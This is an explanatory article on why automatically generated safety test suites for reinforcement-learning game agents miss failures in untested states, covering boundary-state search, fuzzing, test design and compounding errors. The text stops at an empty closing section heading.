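# Coverage gaps in generated safety test suites: why policies fail at untested states and how the gaps are closed

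## Policies, episodes and safety tests

A learned policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, worked out by a computer through trial and error rather than written by a programmer. Researchers can generate safety tests for such policies automatically, but every test suite leaves some situations out. A suite's coverage gap is the set of states that the policy can reach in use but that no test makes it face. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) describes such a gap for an agent that plays the video game Super Mario Bros. After a round of retraining, the agent failed almost none of its safety tests but still earned little reward, because its runs kept ending at one place in the level that no test covered.

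### The game as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that produces these policies, describes a task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states S with a start state s₀, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P and a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the numerical reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

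In the Mario experiments, a state is a stack of four consecutive screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) explain in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, that the images are stacked because a single image does not show whether Mario is jumping or landing. The game accepts 256 button combinations, but Tappler and colleagues allow the agent only two actions, running right and jumping right. A policy π is a function from states to actions, π : S → A. The agent is the whole system that runs the policy.

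An episode is one run, from a start state until the agent completes the task, violates safety or runs out of time. Tappler and colleagues end an episode at goal states, which complete the task, and at unsafe states, which count as safety violations. In Mario, the end of the level is the goal and losing a life is unsafe. Their game environment, Kauten's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym* (2018), gives the player one life when it runs a single level, so the first death ends the episode. Set-ups differ on what happens to an agent that neither dies nor finishes the level, for example because it is stuck in front of a pipe. The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning toolkit, lists the end of the countdown as a separate way for a Mario episode to end, whereas that of Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*, a variant of the same environment, lists only death and reaching the flag at the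 end of the level.

The reward for one step in the experiments of Tappler and colleagues is

((x − x′) + (t − t′) + d) / 100

where x is Mario's horizontal position, t is the time left on the clock, x′ and t′ are the same quantities one step earlier, and d is −25 if Mario has just lost a life and 0 otherwise. Ten units of progress without a tick of the clock earn 0.1, and a death costs 0.25. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

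ret = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), with γ between 0 and 1.

With their setting of γ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps ahead counts for about 8 per cent of its undiscounted value. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

Safety enters this objective only through the penalty d and through the reward that Mario forgoes by dying early, so a high score is no proof of safe play. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* has a measurement of how far the two go together. Across agents with different sets of actions, at four stages of training, the correlation between the share of failed safety tests and the average reward was −0.7. Agents that scored well usually failed fewer tests, then, but the link is too loose for reward to replace the tests. (The Mario agent above shows the reverse case, in which good test results hid a poor score.)

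### How deep Q-learning trains a policy

All the Mario agents here learn by deep Q-learning. The Q stands for the value of an action: Q\*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state that follows. Anyone who had a correct table of these values would have the best policy too, since it would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

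Mario has far too many states for a table, so the agent uses a neural network instead. The network takes the four images as input and returns an estimated value for each action. *Train a Mario-playing RL Agent*, a tutorial by Feng, Subramanian and colleagues whose code the 2022 agents build on, describes the training loop. As the agent plays, the program stores the state, action, reward and next state from every step as an experience. Every third step, the program draws 32 stored experiences at random and uses them to correct the network.

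Suppose the network estimates the value of a jump at 2.0. The jump earns a reward of 0.1, and the network estimates the value of the best action in the next state at 2.4. With γ = 0.95, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 0.1 + 0.95 × 2.4 = 2.38, so the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to move its estimate towards 2.38. The 2.4 is itself an estimate, and a bad one early in training, but over many corrections the estimated values of actions come to reflect the real rewards and penalties they led to. The agents in both Graz papers use a refinement called double deep Q-learning, which keeps a second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, to supply the value of the next state. This reduces the overestimates that arise when one network both picks and values the next action.

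Two details of this procedure affect what a policy does in unfamiliar states. First, the program sometimes takes a random action instead of the one with the highest value, because it would otherwise never learn the value of the alternatives. In Tappler and colleagues' experiments, the chance of a random action starts at 10 per cent and falls towards 1 per cent. Second, the program stores its experiences in a replay buffer and learns from random draws. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early paper on deep Q-learning, justifies this by arguing that successive steps are so similar that learning from them in order is inefficient. The paper also describes a feedback loop in methods that learn only from their latest play, in which the current weights determine which data the agent collects next.

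A replay buffer weakens that loop by mixing in experience from earlier versions of the policy, but it does not eliminate it. A policy that always fails halfway through a level collects no experience from the second half, so the network's values there are unreliable. The buffer in the 2024 experiments also holds only 20,000 steps, or about a hundred episodes of 200 steps each, and discards the oldest steps when it is full.

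### Testing a policy

To test an ordinary function, a tester supplies an input and compares the output with the right answer. An image classifier can be tested this way because each test picture stands alone and has a label. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) contrast this with reinforcement learning, where agents learn from interaction and reward instead of independent labelled samples. In a video game, for example, no label marks "jump" as the right action for a particular screen. Jumping a step too early may do no harm if later actions make up for it, so the tester has to see what follows an action before judging it.

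The policy's own actions also determine which states it reaches next. A tester who repeatedly starts the agent at the beginning of the level sees the states along its usual route and few others. If the agent dies at the first pit, those runs don't show how it would handle the second one.

For this reason, a test case in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* is a sequence of actions that brings the agent to a chosen state. The tester plays this sequence without consulting the policy. The policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps, called the test length, which was 40 in the experiments. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within those steps and passes otherwise. Both the game and the agent may behave somewhat randomly, so the researchers ran each test case ten times and recorded how often it failed. The test length has to be considerably longer than the shortest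 path to the next unsafe state, or even a policy heading straight for a pit would pass.

Under this rule, an agent passes if it survives for the length of the test, even if it gets stuck against a pipe and stays there. In CARLA, a driving simulator, Kang and colleagues count a car as failing if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. Only the collision would be a failure under the Graz group's rule. Failure rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the tests visit the same states.

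Not every paper uses a sequence of actions to set up the situation, either. Kang and colleagues usually use a starting configuration as the test input, such as the 66 numbers that fix the route, the weather and the other vehicles in CARLA. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a simulator state together with a key that fixes all later randomness, so that the same policy always produces the same run. The paper uses the term "test oracle" for the rule that marks a recorded run as a pass or a fail. In all these variants, the tester still chooses where the policy starts, and the policy chooses the actions from there.

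Failing a test is not evidence against a policy if no policy could have succeeded from the starting state, such as when Mario is already falling into a pit. Betten and colleagues accept a test case only if at least one of several policies passes it, and Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a separately trained policy completes the task from the same starting point. Both checks can exclude a test that is solvable but too hard for the available policies. Tappler and colleagues avoid most of the problem by taking their test states from a successful run, at points where some action leads to certain failure and another still avoids it.

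A test suite is a set of test cases selected from all the possible ones. Betten and colleagues treat the selection as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find, within a limited budget, the set that does best on some measure of quality, such as the number of faults it exposes or the share of states it covers. Even if a policy passes the whole suite, any claim about untested states needs a further argument.

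### Fuzzing and demonstrations

Fuzzing is a technique from software testing for finding corner cases that the developer did not think of. A fuzzer makes many random changes to known inputs, runs the software on the changed inputs and often keeps the promising ones to change further. When testing a policy, it can alter the starting configuration, as in the methods that Kang and colleagues compare, and look for starts from which the agent crashes.

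It can also alter a sequence of actions, as in the Graz group's program, which begins with one sequence that completes the level. The program inserts, removes, replaces or appends actions, and sometimes joins the front of one sequence to the back of another. It favours sequences that earn a high reward and visit new states. This produces a varied set of runs, and the successful ones can be used for training.

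A trace is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run, and a demonstration is a trace used as a training example. Demonstrations usually come from human experts or a previously trained agent. Tappler and colleagues object that both sources tend to offer little variety, so they use fuzzing to produce their demonstrations instead.

Tests and demonstrations may both start as a sequence of button presses, but only demonstrations are used to train the policy. A test case puts the policy into a state and measures what it does there. A demonstration adds a state and a good action to the training data. A place in the level may therefore appear in the tests but not in the training data, or the other way round.

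### Why no suite covers every state

An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels, each in one of 256 shades of grey. That makes 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images, a number with 16,993 digits. A full state consists of four images, so there are 256²⁸²²⁴ possible states, a number with nearly 68,000 digits.

Almost all of these images are noise that the game never draws, so the count exaggerates the tester's problem. The number of possible action sequences is a fairer measure. In the sample log that Feng and colleagues print, 40 episodes of almost entirely random play last 221 steps on average. With two actions, even 200 steps allow 2²⁰⁰ sequences, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Many of those end early in a pit, and many others pass through the same states, but no plausible amount of merging would leave few enough for a computer to run. Betten and colleagues also rule out exhaustive testing because the state space is too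 large. Tappler and colleagues generated a suite of 31 test cases for the third level of the game.

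## How a safety test suite is generated by search

A program generates the 31 test cases for the third level by searching for one way through it, without using a learned policy. The program records each place where it had to turn back, and each of these becomes a test case. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* introduced the method, and Tappler and colleagues reused it for their repair experiments.

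The Graz group took the idea from competitions in Mario and the dungeon game NetHack, where symbolic programs did best and found solutions faster than neural networks. This kind of search needs no training, only the ability to play, to return to an earlier point and try something else, and to detect whether a run has reached the goal or an unsafe state.

### Finding the reference trace

A depth-first search follows one sequence of actions as far as it can before trying another. From the start state, the program takes the first action on its list, does the same in the next state, and so on. When it enters an unsafe state, it backtracks to the previous state and tries the next action there. If every action in that state has failed, it goes back one state further. It skips any state it has visited before, so it can't loop forever. The search ends when it reaches a goal state.

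A fatal mistake in Mario can come several steps before the death. Suppose Mario runs off the edge of a pit. No button press during the fall can save him, but the program has no way to detect this, so it tries the alternatives to the last button press, then to the one before, and so on. Eventually it backs up to a state where Mario is still on the ground and a jump clears the pit. The testers want that state because it is the last point on this path where the death was avoidable.

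*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* defines bad states and boundary states. A bad state is one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one of its actions has a non-zero chance of leading to a bad state. Mario is in a boundary state at the edge and in a bad state once he is falling.

Nobody can compute these sets exactly for a game that can only be sampled by playing it. In practice, the program keeps the path that reached the goal, called the reference trace, and counts a state on it as a boundary state if the search backtracked to it from a failed branch. The reference trace has to complete the task, but it doesn't have to be fast or score highly.

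The paper illustrates the search with eleven states, s₀ to s₁₀, and two actions, a and b. The search takes a from s₀ to s₁ and a again to s₂. It continues to s₃, s₄ and s₅ without finding a way to the goal, so it abandons s₂ through s₅ and returns to s₁. There it tries b, which leads to s₆, and from s₆ it takes a to s₇. In s₇ it again tries a first, enters s₈ and s₉, and abandons both. It then returns to s₇, tries b and reaches s₁₀, a goal state.

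By this point the program has a list of every state it entered, a list of the actions that led into them, and a set of abandoned states, {s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅, s₈, s₉}. Removing the abandoned states leaves the reference trace:

s₀ –a→ s₁ –b→ s₆ –a→ s₇ –b→ s₁₀

The boundary states are s₁ and s₇, because in both the search entered an abandoned state before it found the action that worked. In s₀ and s₆ the first action it tried worked, so it recorded nothing there, even though the untried action may have been fatal.

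The program can also record boundary states that don't meet the formal definition. It abandons a state if all its actions lead back to states it has already visited, even though an agent there may be in no danger, and the state before it then counts as a boundary state. This should be rare in Mario when the only actions are running and jumping to the right, because according to the paper, moving only to the right leaves the state space almost free of loops. It could happen more often in a gridworld, a maze of square fields in which the agent can turn round.

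The search is much faster than training. Tappler and colleagues report that it took about 8 seconds for the first level, 153 for the second, 75 for the third and 18 for the fourth, while an ordinary deep Q-learning agent trained for 4 to 54 hours on the same levels. One reason is that the search uses only two actions, which are enough to complete most levels. Even so, ten steps in the air before a death allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of button presses, and the program may have to rule out all of them. The 2022 paper therefore suggests merging similar states, for example by ignoring the clock, so that the program can detect when it has already explored a situation.

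### Searching when outcomes are random

In the example, each action has one outcome. If the environment behaves randomly, a single attempt may show a harmless outcome and miss a fatal one, so the search repeats every action in every state it visits. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* has a formula for the number of repetitions. Let p be the smallest non-zero probability of any transition in the environment. An outcome with this probability stays hidden through n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To observe it with confidence c, the program needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − c, and solving for n gives

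rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

For c = 0.9 and p = 0.1 the result is 21.9, so the program has to try each action 22 times. A rarer outcome, with p = 0.01, takes 230 attempts at the same confidence.

The 90 per cent confidence applies to seeing one particular outcome of one action, but the paper describes it as confidence that the search has visited any reachable state. The chance of seeing all outcomes is lower. If ten actions each have an outcome with a probability of 0.1, the chance that 22 repetitions of each action reveal all ten is only about 35 per cent. The formula also needs a value for p, which a tester who can only play the game has to guess. If the guess is too high, the search makes too few attempts and may miss the rare accidents that a safety test should include.

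### From boundary states to test cases

The Graz group uses two standard software testing techniques to turn the boundary states into tests. One is boundary value testing. If a program should admit people aged 18 and over, a tester tries 17, 18 and 19, because mistakes such as writing "greater than" instead of "at least" only show up near the limit. The other is combinatorial testing, which looks for faults that appear only when certain inputs occur together.

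The simple suite has one test case for each boundary state, containing the reference trace's actions up to that state. In the example, the test for s₁ is the single action ⟨a⟩ and the test for s₇ is ⟨a, b, a⟩. The 31 test cases for the third level are a suite of this type. For the fourth level, Tappler and colleagues obtained 16. They take this as a sign that the third level is harder, since it produced almost twice as many tests despite being fairly short.

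The interval suite adds tests slightly before and after each boundary state. For an interval size i and a boundary state at depth d, it contains the first d + j actions of the reference trace for every whole number j from −i to i. This gives at most 2i + 1 tests per boundary state. With i = 1, the example yields sequences of length 0, 1 and 2 around s₁ and of length 2, 3 and 4 around s₇. The sequence of length 2 occurs twice but counts once. The paper classes the sequence of length 4 as invalid because it ends at the goal and leaves the policy nothing to do. The remaining four tests start the policy in s₀, s₁, s₆ and s₇. In Mario, a test that starts a few steps early gives the agent more time to prepare for a pit, while one that starts a few steps late may put it in the middle of a jump that it has to finish.

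The action-coverage suite varies the approach to the boundary state. The program follows the reference trace until k steps before the boundary state and then plays every sequence of k actions. For a set of actions A, this gives |A|ᵏ test cases per boundary state. For k = 1, the test cases in the example are ⟨a⟩ and ⟨b⟩ for s₁, and ⟨a, b, a⟩ and ⟨a, b, b⟩ for s₇. One sequence always repeats the test from the simple suite, and the others can lead away from the reference trace.

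The number of tests grows fast with k. Two actions and k = 2 give four tests per boundary state, but five actions and k = 3 give 125. In one 2022 experiment, on the second level, the researchers ran out of time before the k = 2 suite finished for the agent with the most actions.

The search does not depend on the policy, so several agents can take the same tests, as can one agent before and after retraining. A lot of current safety testing is instead built around the agent being tested. For example, *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses CureFuzz, which fuzzes the starting state to make the agent crash. Such a search can target a particular agent's weak points, but two agents tested this way will generally not have faced the same situations.

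### Why hopeless states are left out

Boundary value testing of ordinary software covers both sides of a limit. For example, if a program must refuse users under 18, a tester checks that it refuses a 17-year-old. In Mario, there is no correct response beyond the boundary, so testing those states would only add the same number of failures to every agent's result. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* therefore leaves them out of the interval suite.

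The simple and interval suites therefore use only states on the reference trace. The rest of the trace leads safely from each of these states to the goal, which shows that a safe path exists. In a random environment, this proves only that success is possible, not that it is likely.

Action-coverage tests don't have this guarantee. Replacing one action just before a pit may put Mario in the air with no chance of reaching the other side. The paper discards a test as invalid if its actions consistently end the episode by themselves. But a falling Mario is still alive when the policy takes over, so the test stays in the suite and the policy fails it. Some failures in this suite may therefore be caused by the test rather than the policy, and the simple and interval suites are better evidence of a fault in the policy.

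Testers who generate whole environments have no reference trace. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that instead runs a separate search for every task. AIProbe spreads its samples evenly over the range of each adjustable feature, such as the size of a grid and the number of lava fields in it, and then picks start and goal positions. A planner with the same actions as the agent, but no access to its policy, looks for a safe solution. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner finds a safe solution and to the environment if it doesn't, for instance because lava blocks every route.

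AIProbe can check whether any task in the range it samples is solvable, while the Graz method can confirm this only for states along one path. A plan found by the planner Mehta and colleagues use proves that the task is solvable. But the planner searches only to a limited depth, so a longer solution may still exist when it finds none.

### Running a test and counting failures

The fail frequency of a test case is the share of its runs in which the agent enters an unsafe state within the test length. A suite's fail frequency is the average over its test cases, so a result of 10 per cent could mean that the agent always fails at one in ten boundary states, or that it fails in one in ten runs at every boundary state.

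One run is enough to determine whether a test passes if the policy and the environment are deterministic, as He and colleagues assume.

When outcomes are random, even the ten runs per test used in the 2022 experiments can miss failures. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of dying in each run at a boundary state has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving all ten. The appendix to *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar case. At boundary state 11, one agent had failures in the simple suite but none in a larger suite that contains the same test. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to random behaviour. Recording no failures at a single boundary state is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe there, and an average over many boundary states is more reliable.

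A test has to be long enough for a bad decision to end in a death, but Tappler and colleagues also keep it short enough that the agent does not reach the next boundary state, so that each test measures how the agent handles one danger and the results are independent of each other. Where pits follow closely on one another, it may be hard to satisfy both requirements. (Their tests also replace an occasional action of the policy with a random one.)

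### What the suites found in 2022

The first experiments with the method compared agents that differed in the actions available to them. The "2-moves" agent could run fast and jump to the right. The "basic" agent could also run slowly to the right and to the left. The "right-complex" agent had the basic agent's actions except running left, plus others that involve pressing up and down, which gave it the largest set. The main results are for agents trained for 80,000 episodes on the first level, twice as many as recommended in the tutorial on which the researchers based their code. The researchers stopped there because the second 40,000 episodes had brought little improvement.

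Every suite found safety violations in every agent. On the simple suite, the right-complex agent failed about 38 per cent of the time and the 2-moves agent 10 per cent. These are failure rates after the tester placed an agent in a dangerous spot. They don't measure the chance of dying in a normal game, where an agent might approach the same pit differently or die before reaching it.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a larger set of actions makes training harder, and that the ability to run left adds many states for the basic agent to learn about. The 2-moves agent may also have done better because the search that produced the reference trace used exactly its two actions. Mario therefore reaches each boundary state running fast and jumping, which is how the 2-moves agent always plays, whereas the other agents may have spent more of their training in slower approaches.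 All three agents can make those two moves, so each could have passed the tests, but the situations may have been less familiar to some. The paper appears to rely on a single training run for each type of agent, so part of the difference could be luck.

The right-complex agent had the fewest failures at the early boundary states, which it had explored most. At boundary states 3 and 4, the interval suite found violations that the simple suite had missed. So passing a test at a boundary state does not show that the agent is safe a few steps earlier or later, even on the same path.

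These experiments also produced the correlation of −0.7 between fail frequency and reward. Its square is 0.49, so a straight-line relation with reward accounts for about half of the variation in fail frequency. After 20,000 episodes of training, the basic agent was the safest but earned the lowest reward, plausibly because an agent that makes little progress meets few dangers. After 80,000 episodes, the 2-moves agent was the safest and earned the highest reward.

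The researchers also tried to make agents safer by changing the reward. In the normal scheme, an agent could gain up to 5 points for progress in a single step and lost 25 for dying. In the alternative, it gained 10 points for completing each of the level's five segments, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy, and still lost 25 for dying. The researchers expected the penalty to carry more weight because there were fewer points to collect. After 20,000 episodes, however, these agents behaved less safely than those trained under the normal scheme in every comparison except that of the right-complex agents on the simple suite. The change did help at boundary state 12, where the right-complex agent had behaved unsafely under the normal scheme. The researchers suggest that training may have worked less well because the rewards were so infrequent, and these agents' low scores fit that explanation.

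The second level has more boundary states, and agents trained for it did considerably worse than those on the first. The 2-moves agent was again the safest, but it failed almost every time at several boundary states. The reference trace reaches the end of the level from those states using the same two moves.

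## What a coverage gap is and why policies fail in it

The suite found the failures on the second level because it put the agent into the states where they occur. The same agent could fail just as often in other states, and no test would show it unless the policy happened to reach those states after taking over in a test.

### The definition

Let R(π) be the set of states that a policy π can reach when it plays from the start state. Let C(π, T) be the set of states in which π has to choose an action when a tester runs the suite T. The coverage gap is everything in the first set that is missing from the second:

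G(π, T) = R(π) \ C(π, T).

The states that Mario passes through while the tester plays the opening actions do not count towards C, because the policy makes no decisions there. For example, a test that starts the policy at step 150 covers no states before that step.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes R more precise by dividing states into three sets. On-policy states are those that an agent encounters with more than some small probability α when it follows its own policy from the start, and R(π) is the set of these states. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach but this one does not, and unreachable states are those that no policy reaches. In practice, a tester needs α to be above zero, because an agent that occasionally acts at random can eventually reach almost any reachable state.

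Tests can also start in off-policy states. These tests may expose real weaknesses, but they shrink the gap only if the policy returns to its usual route before the test ends. A suite can therefore be large and still cover little of what the policy does in use.

Both sets depend on π. Suppose a policy clears two obstacles within the 40 steps after a boundary state, but after retraining it stops in front of the first one. The policy still passes the same test case, but the test no longer covers the second obstacle. Running an unchanged suite before and after retraining compares the policies fairly at the starting states, but the states that follow may differ.

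*DreamTest* (2026) describes a similar problem with evaluations that rely on failures logged during training. The failure labels can be out of date by the time training ends, so the paper's protocol reruns the configurations with the final agent. A log of covered states goes out of date in the same way. Even the suites of Betten and colleagues, which are meant for any policy, fix only where the tests start, and each policy determines where they go from there.

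ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. An undiscovered failure in a coverage gap corresponds to the standard's class of unknown hazardous scenarios.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a level has a reference trace of 300 steps, and the search has recorded boundary states at steps 40, 90, 150 and 260. Each test lasts 40 steps. If the policy moves at the same pace as the trace, the four tests cover steps 40 to 80, 90 to 130, 150 to 190 and 260 to 300, which is 160 of the 300 steps. The longest untested stretch, from step 190 to step 260, contains a pit at step 215. A policy that runs into this pit every time can still pass all four tests.

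Longer tests would be of only limited help. If all tests have the same length and each has to end before the next boundary state, as in Tappler and colleagues' experiments, they can last only about 50 steps here, because the closest two boundary states are at steps 40 and 90. Tests of that length span 190 steps in total, but the third ends at step 200, 15 steps before the pit. The tester could instead let each test run up to the next boundary state. The tests would then span everything from step 40 onwards, provided that the policy keeps moving. However, the third test would last 110 steps, and a failure in it would be weaker evidence of how the policy handles the danger at step 150.

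Even the figure of 160 steps makes the suite look more thorough than it is. At any point in the level, Mario can be on the ground or in the air, fast or slow, and the enemies can be in various positions. A test run tests only one of these combinations at each step.

### Other reasons why tests miss a failure

A suite can also miss a failure at a state it covers. One reason is that it repeats the test too few times, as at boundary state 11 in the 2022 experiments. More runs of the same test would reveal the failure.

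A test can also be too short. Say Mario runs off an edge 35 steps into a 40-step test and is still falling when the test ends. The suite covered the state in which the policy made its mistake, but the test stopped before the consequence.

In other cases, the pass/fail rule doesn't count the problem as a failure. Tappler and colleagues note that agents can get stuck at obstacles on the second level, where ordinary deep Q-learning took more than twice as long as their demonstration-based method. A stuck agent passes its safety tests, and adding starting states wouldn't change this result, so the tester has to change the rule.

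The last look-alike is a state from which no policy could succeed. A tester who sees that episodes end in a pit might notice that no test starts in the air above it. That state is in the gap by definition, but the fall can't be avoided from there, so the new test has to start before the mistake that led to it. For this reason, *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) restricts its tests to states it calls controllable. A controllable state lies on a run with a high return and has enough steps left after it for a full test.

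A log of the states in which the policy acted during the tests helps tell these cases apart. If the state where the policy made its mistake is in the log, the tester should look at the repetitions, the test length and the pass rule. If the state isn't in the log, the suite has a gap there.

### Dangerous states that the search never records

One source of gaps is the search algorithm in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, which records a boundary state only where it had to backtrack. Suppose a state has two actions, which the algorithm always tries in the same order. If the first action leads to the goal, the algorithm never tries the second and records nothing. If both fail, the state isn't on the trace.

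Without loops or random outcomes, the recorded boundary states are therefore exactly the states in which the reference trace takes the second action. In the eleven-state example, the trace takes action b only in the two boundary states.

In Mario, a program that tries running first will record places where running is fatal and jumping is safe, but not places where jumping is fatal and running is safe, for instance because a jump would carry Mario into a flying enemy. A program that tries jumping first would find the enemy and miss the pit. This could explain the invented level, since such a program might clear the pit at step 215 without backtracking.

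The formal definition of a boundary state does not depend on which actions the search tried, so it does not have this bias. The 2022 paper treats the recorded states as a subset of the states that meet the definition.

A tester could look for the missing states by going back along the finished trace and trying the remaining actions. In the invented level, that would mean trying 296 more actions, one for each step without a recorded boundary state. Many of these checks would be quick, because the program can stop as soon as it finds a safe continuation. Fatal actions would take longer to check, because the program has to rule out every continuation before it can call an action fatal. The Graz papers do not report how many dangerous states their search misses, so it is hard to say how much this would improve a real suite.

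With more than two actions, the same problem affects every action after the successful one in the order. Actions that the search doesn't use also go unchecked, such as running left, which one of the 2022 agents could do.

### Routes that leave the reference trace

Checking every action along the trace would still miss dangers on other routes. If the trace in the invented level crosses the pit on a platform while the policy stays on the ground, nothing would lead the search to record the pit, whichever action it tries first.

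Tappler and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld of three rooms with doors and lava. Their figure shows the reference trace as one path through the rooms, with its boundary states. Lightning bolts mark other dangerous cells that are not in the suite. An agent that crosses a room by a different path can end up in one of these untested cells.

The trained policy did go there. The researchers found that its path was more likely to run into the marked cells, while the retrained policy avoided them. It is unclear how often the trained policy failed, because the text gives a failure rate of 0.16 over 5,000 test cases, but the axis of the accompanying chart ends at 0.03.

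The tests can reach some of these cells by accident, because the program replaces the policy's action with a random one in 1 per cent of steps. In a 40-step test, the chance of at least one replacement is about 33 per cent. If there are only two actions, half of the random choices will match the policy's own, so the chance of at least one different action is about 18 per cent. Even then, one different action has to be enough to take the agent into a dangerous cell it would otherwise have avoided. The random actions widen the coverage a little, mostly to places close to the policy's path from the tested states.

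Lan and colleagues measured how agents' failure rates change when tests start partway along another agent's path. They trained 160 agents to control four kinds of simulated robot, with ten agents for each combination of robot and training algorithm. Each agent then took over partway through successful runs by other agents. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, agents trained with the PPO algorithm failed 3.9 per cent of the time in ordinary testing and 81.6 per cent of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. For SAC, another algorithm, the failure rate rose from 0.92 to 38 per cent.

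Six of the Humanoid agents visited states that hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm. Lan and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional plot, which can exaggerate the distance between groups, but the videos they watched are consistent with it. Each agent balances in its own posture, so an agent that takes over from another must first correct the posture without falling.

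These results show two problems with a suite built on one reference trace. An agent may fail in a state that it would never have reached by itself, and if it passes there, the tester has learned little about the states it does reach. Some of the agents had been trained to cope with disturbed observations, but this did not reliably help, so coping with small disturbances is evidently a different skill from continuing from a state that another agent reached. On Walker2d, another two-legged robot, these agents failed about as often as the ordinary PPO agents when they took over from others.

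The size of the effect depends on the task. On Ant, which has four legs and rarely falls over, the failure rates were only 2 to 10 per cent. Mario with two actions is probably between Ant and the humanoid robot. An agent that can only run and jump to the right has fewer ways to leave the trace than a humanoid does, but a missed jump is fatal.

### How small errors compound

A policy trained to copy an expert's actions, as in imitation learning, can quickly drift away from a path on which it performs well. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from its errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

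Suppose the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the task lasts T steps, and J is the expected total cost. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square arises because the policy's actions affect which states it sees next. At each step, the policy has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path. It may then reach states for which it has no examples and get all the remaining steps wrong. A mistake at step t can thus spoil T − t further steps, and summing ε(T − t) over the whole task gives roughly εT²/2.

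With ε = 0.001 and T = 300, the policy would make 0.3 mistakes on average if it always stayed on the expert's path. The bound allows an extra cost of 90. This is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the cost does grow with T².

They also give conditions under which it grows only linearly. The error rate ε has to be measured in the states that the policy itself visits. In addition, one wrong action must not raise the remaining cost by more than some amount u, assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. Then

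J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and does not grow with the length of the task. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.3. But if a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as running into a pit can, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 90 again. Training on the policy's own states can still make such mistakes rarer, but it does not make each one less harmful.

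Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger to get a low error rate in those states. In each round, the current policy plays, the expert supplies the right action for every state the policy visited, and the program trains the next policy on all the data collected so far. For the linear guarantee to hold, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. Some policy must also be able to fit all the collected data well, and the training loss must be convex, which a deep network's loss generally is not.

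In a test of DAgger on Super Mario Bros., a planning program served as the expert. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that only copied it had never seen what to do right next to one. Mario often got stuck there, and more demonstrations from the planner did not help. With DAgger, the policy also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then showed it how to get out. Its best version travelled 3,030 units on average, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

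The Graz group's ordinary agents learn from their own play, so these bounds do not apply to them directly, but they do describe a problem with the tests. Each test puts the policy back on the reference trace, which removes any drift that would have built up by that point in a normal game. A policy can therefore look reliable in four short tests and still fail over the whole level. By the same worst-case arithmetic, four separate tests of 40 steps allow an extra loss of 4 × 40² × 0.001 = 6.4, compared with 90 for one game of 300 steps.

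Later research shows that how badly errors compound depends on the type of task. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound less severely when states and actions are discrete, and a different training loss may stop them from getting worse with the length of the task. Mario is in this group because its actions are two button combinations. When actions are continuous, as in steering a car or moving a robot's joints, errors can grow exponentially. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that this can happen even in a system that is stable by itself. It also gives preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage prevents this growth. Lan and colleagues' robots have continuous actions, which is one more reason not to expect failure rates of 80 per cent in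 Mario.

### Whether good behaviour carries over to untested states

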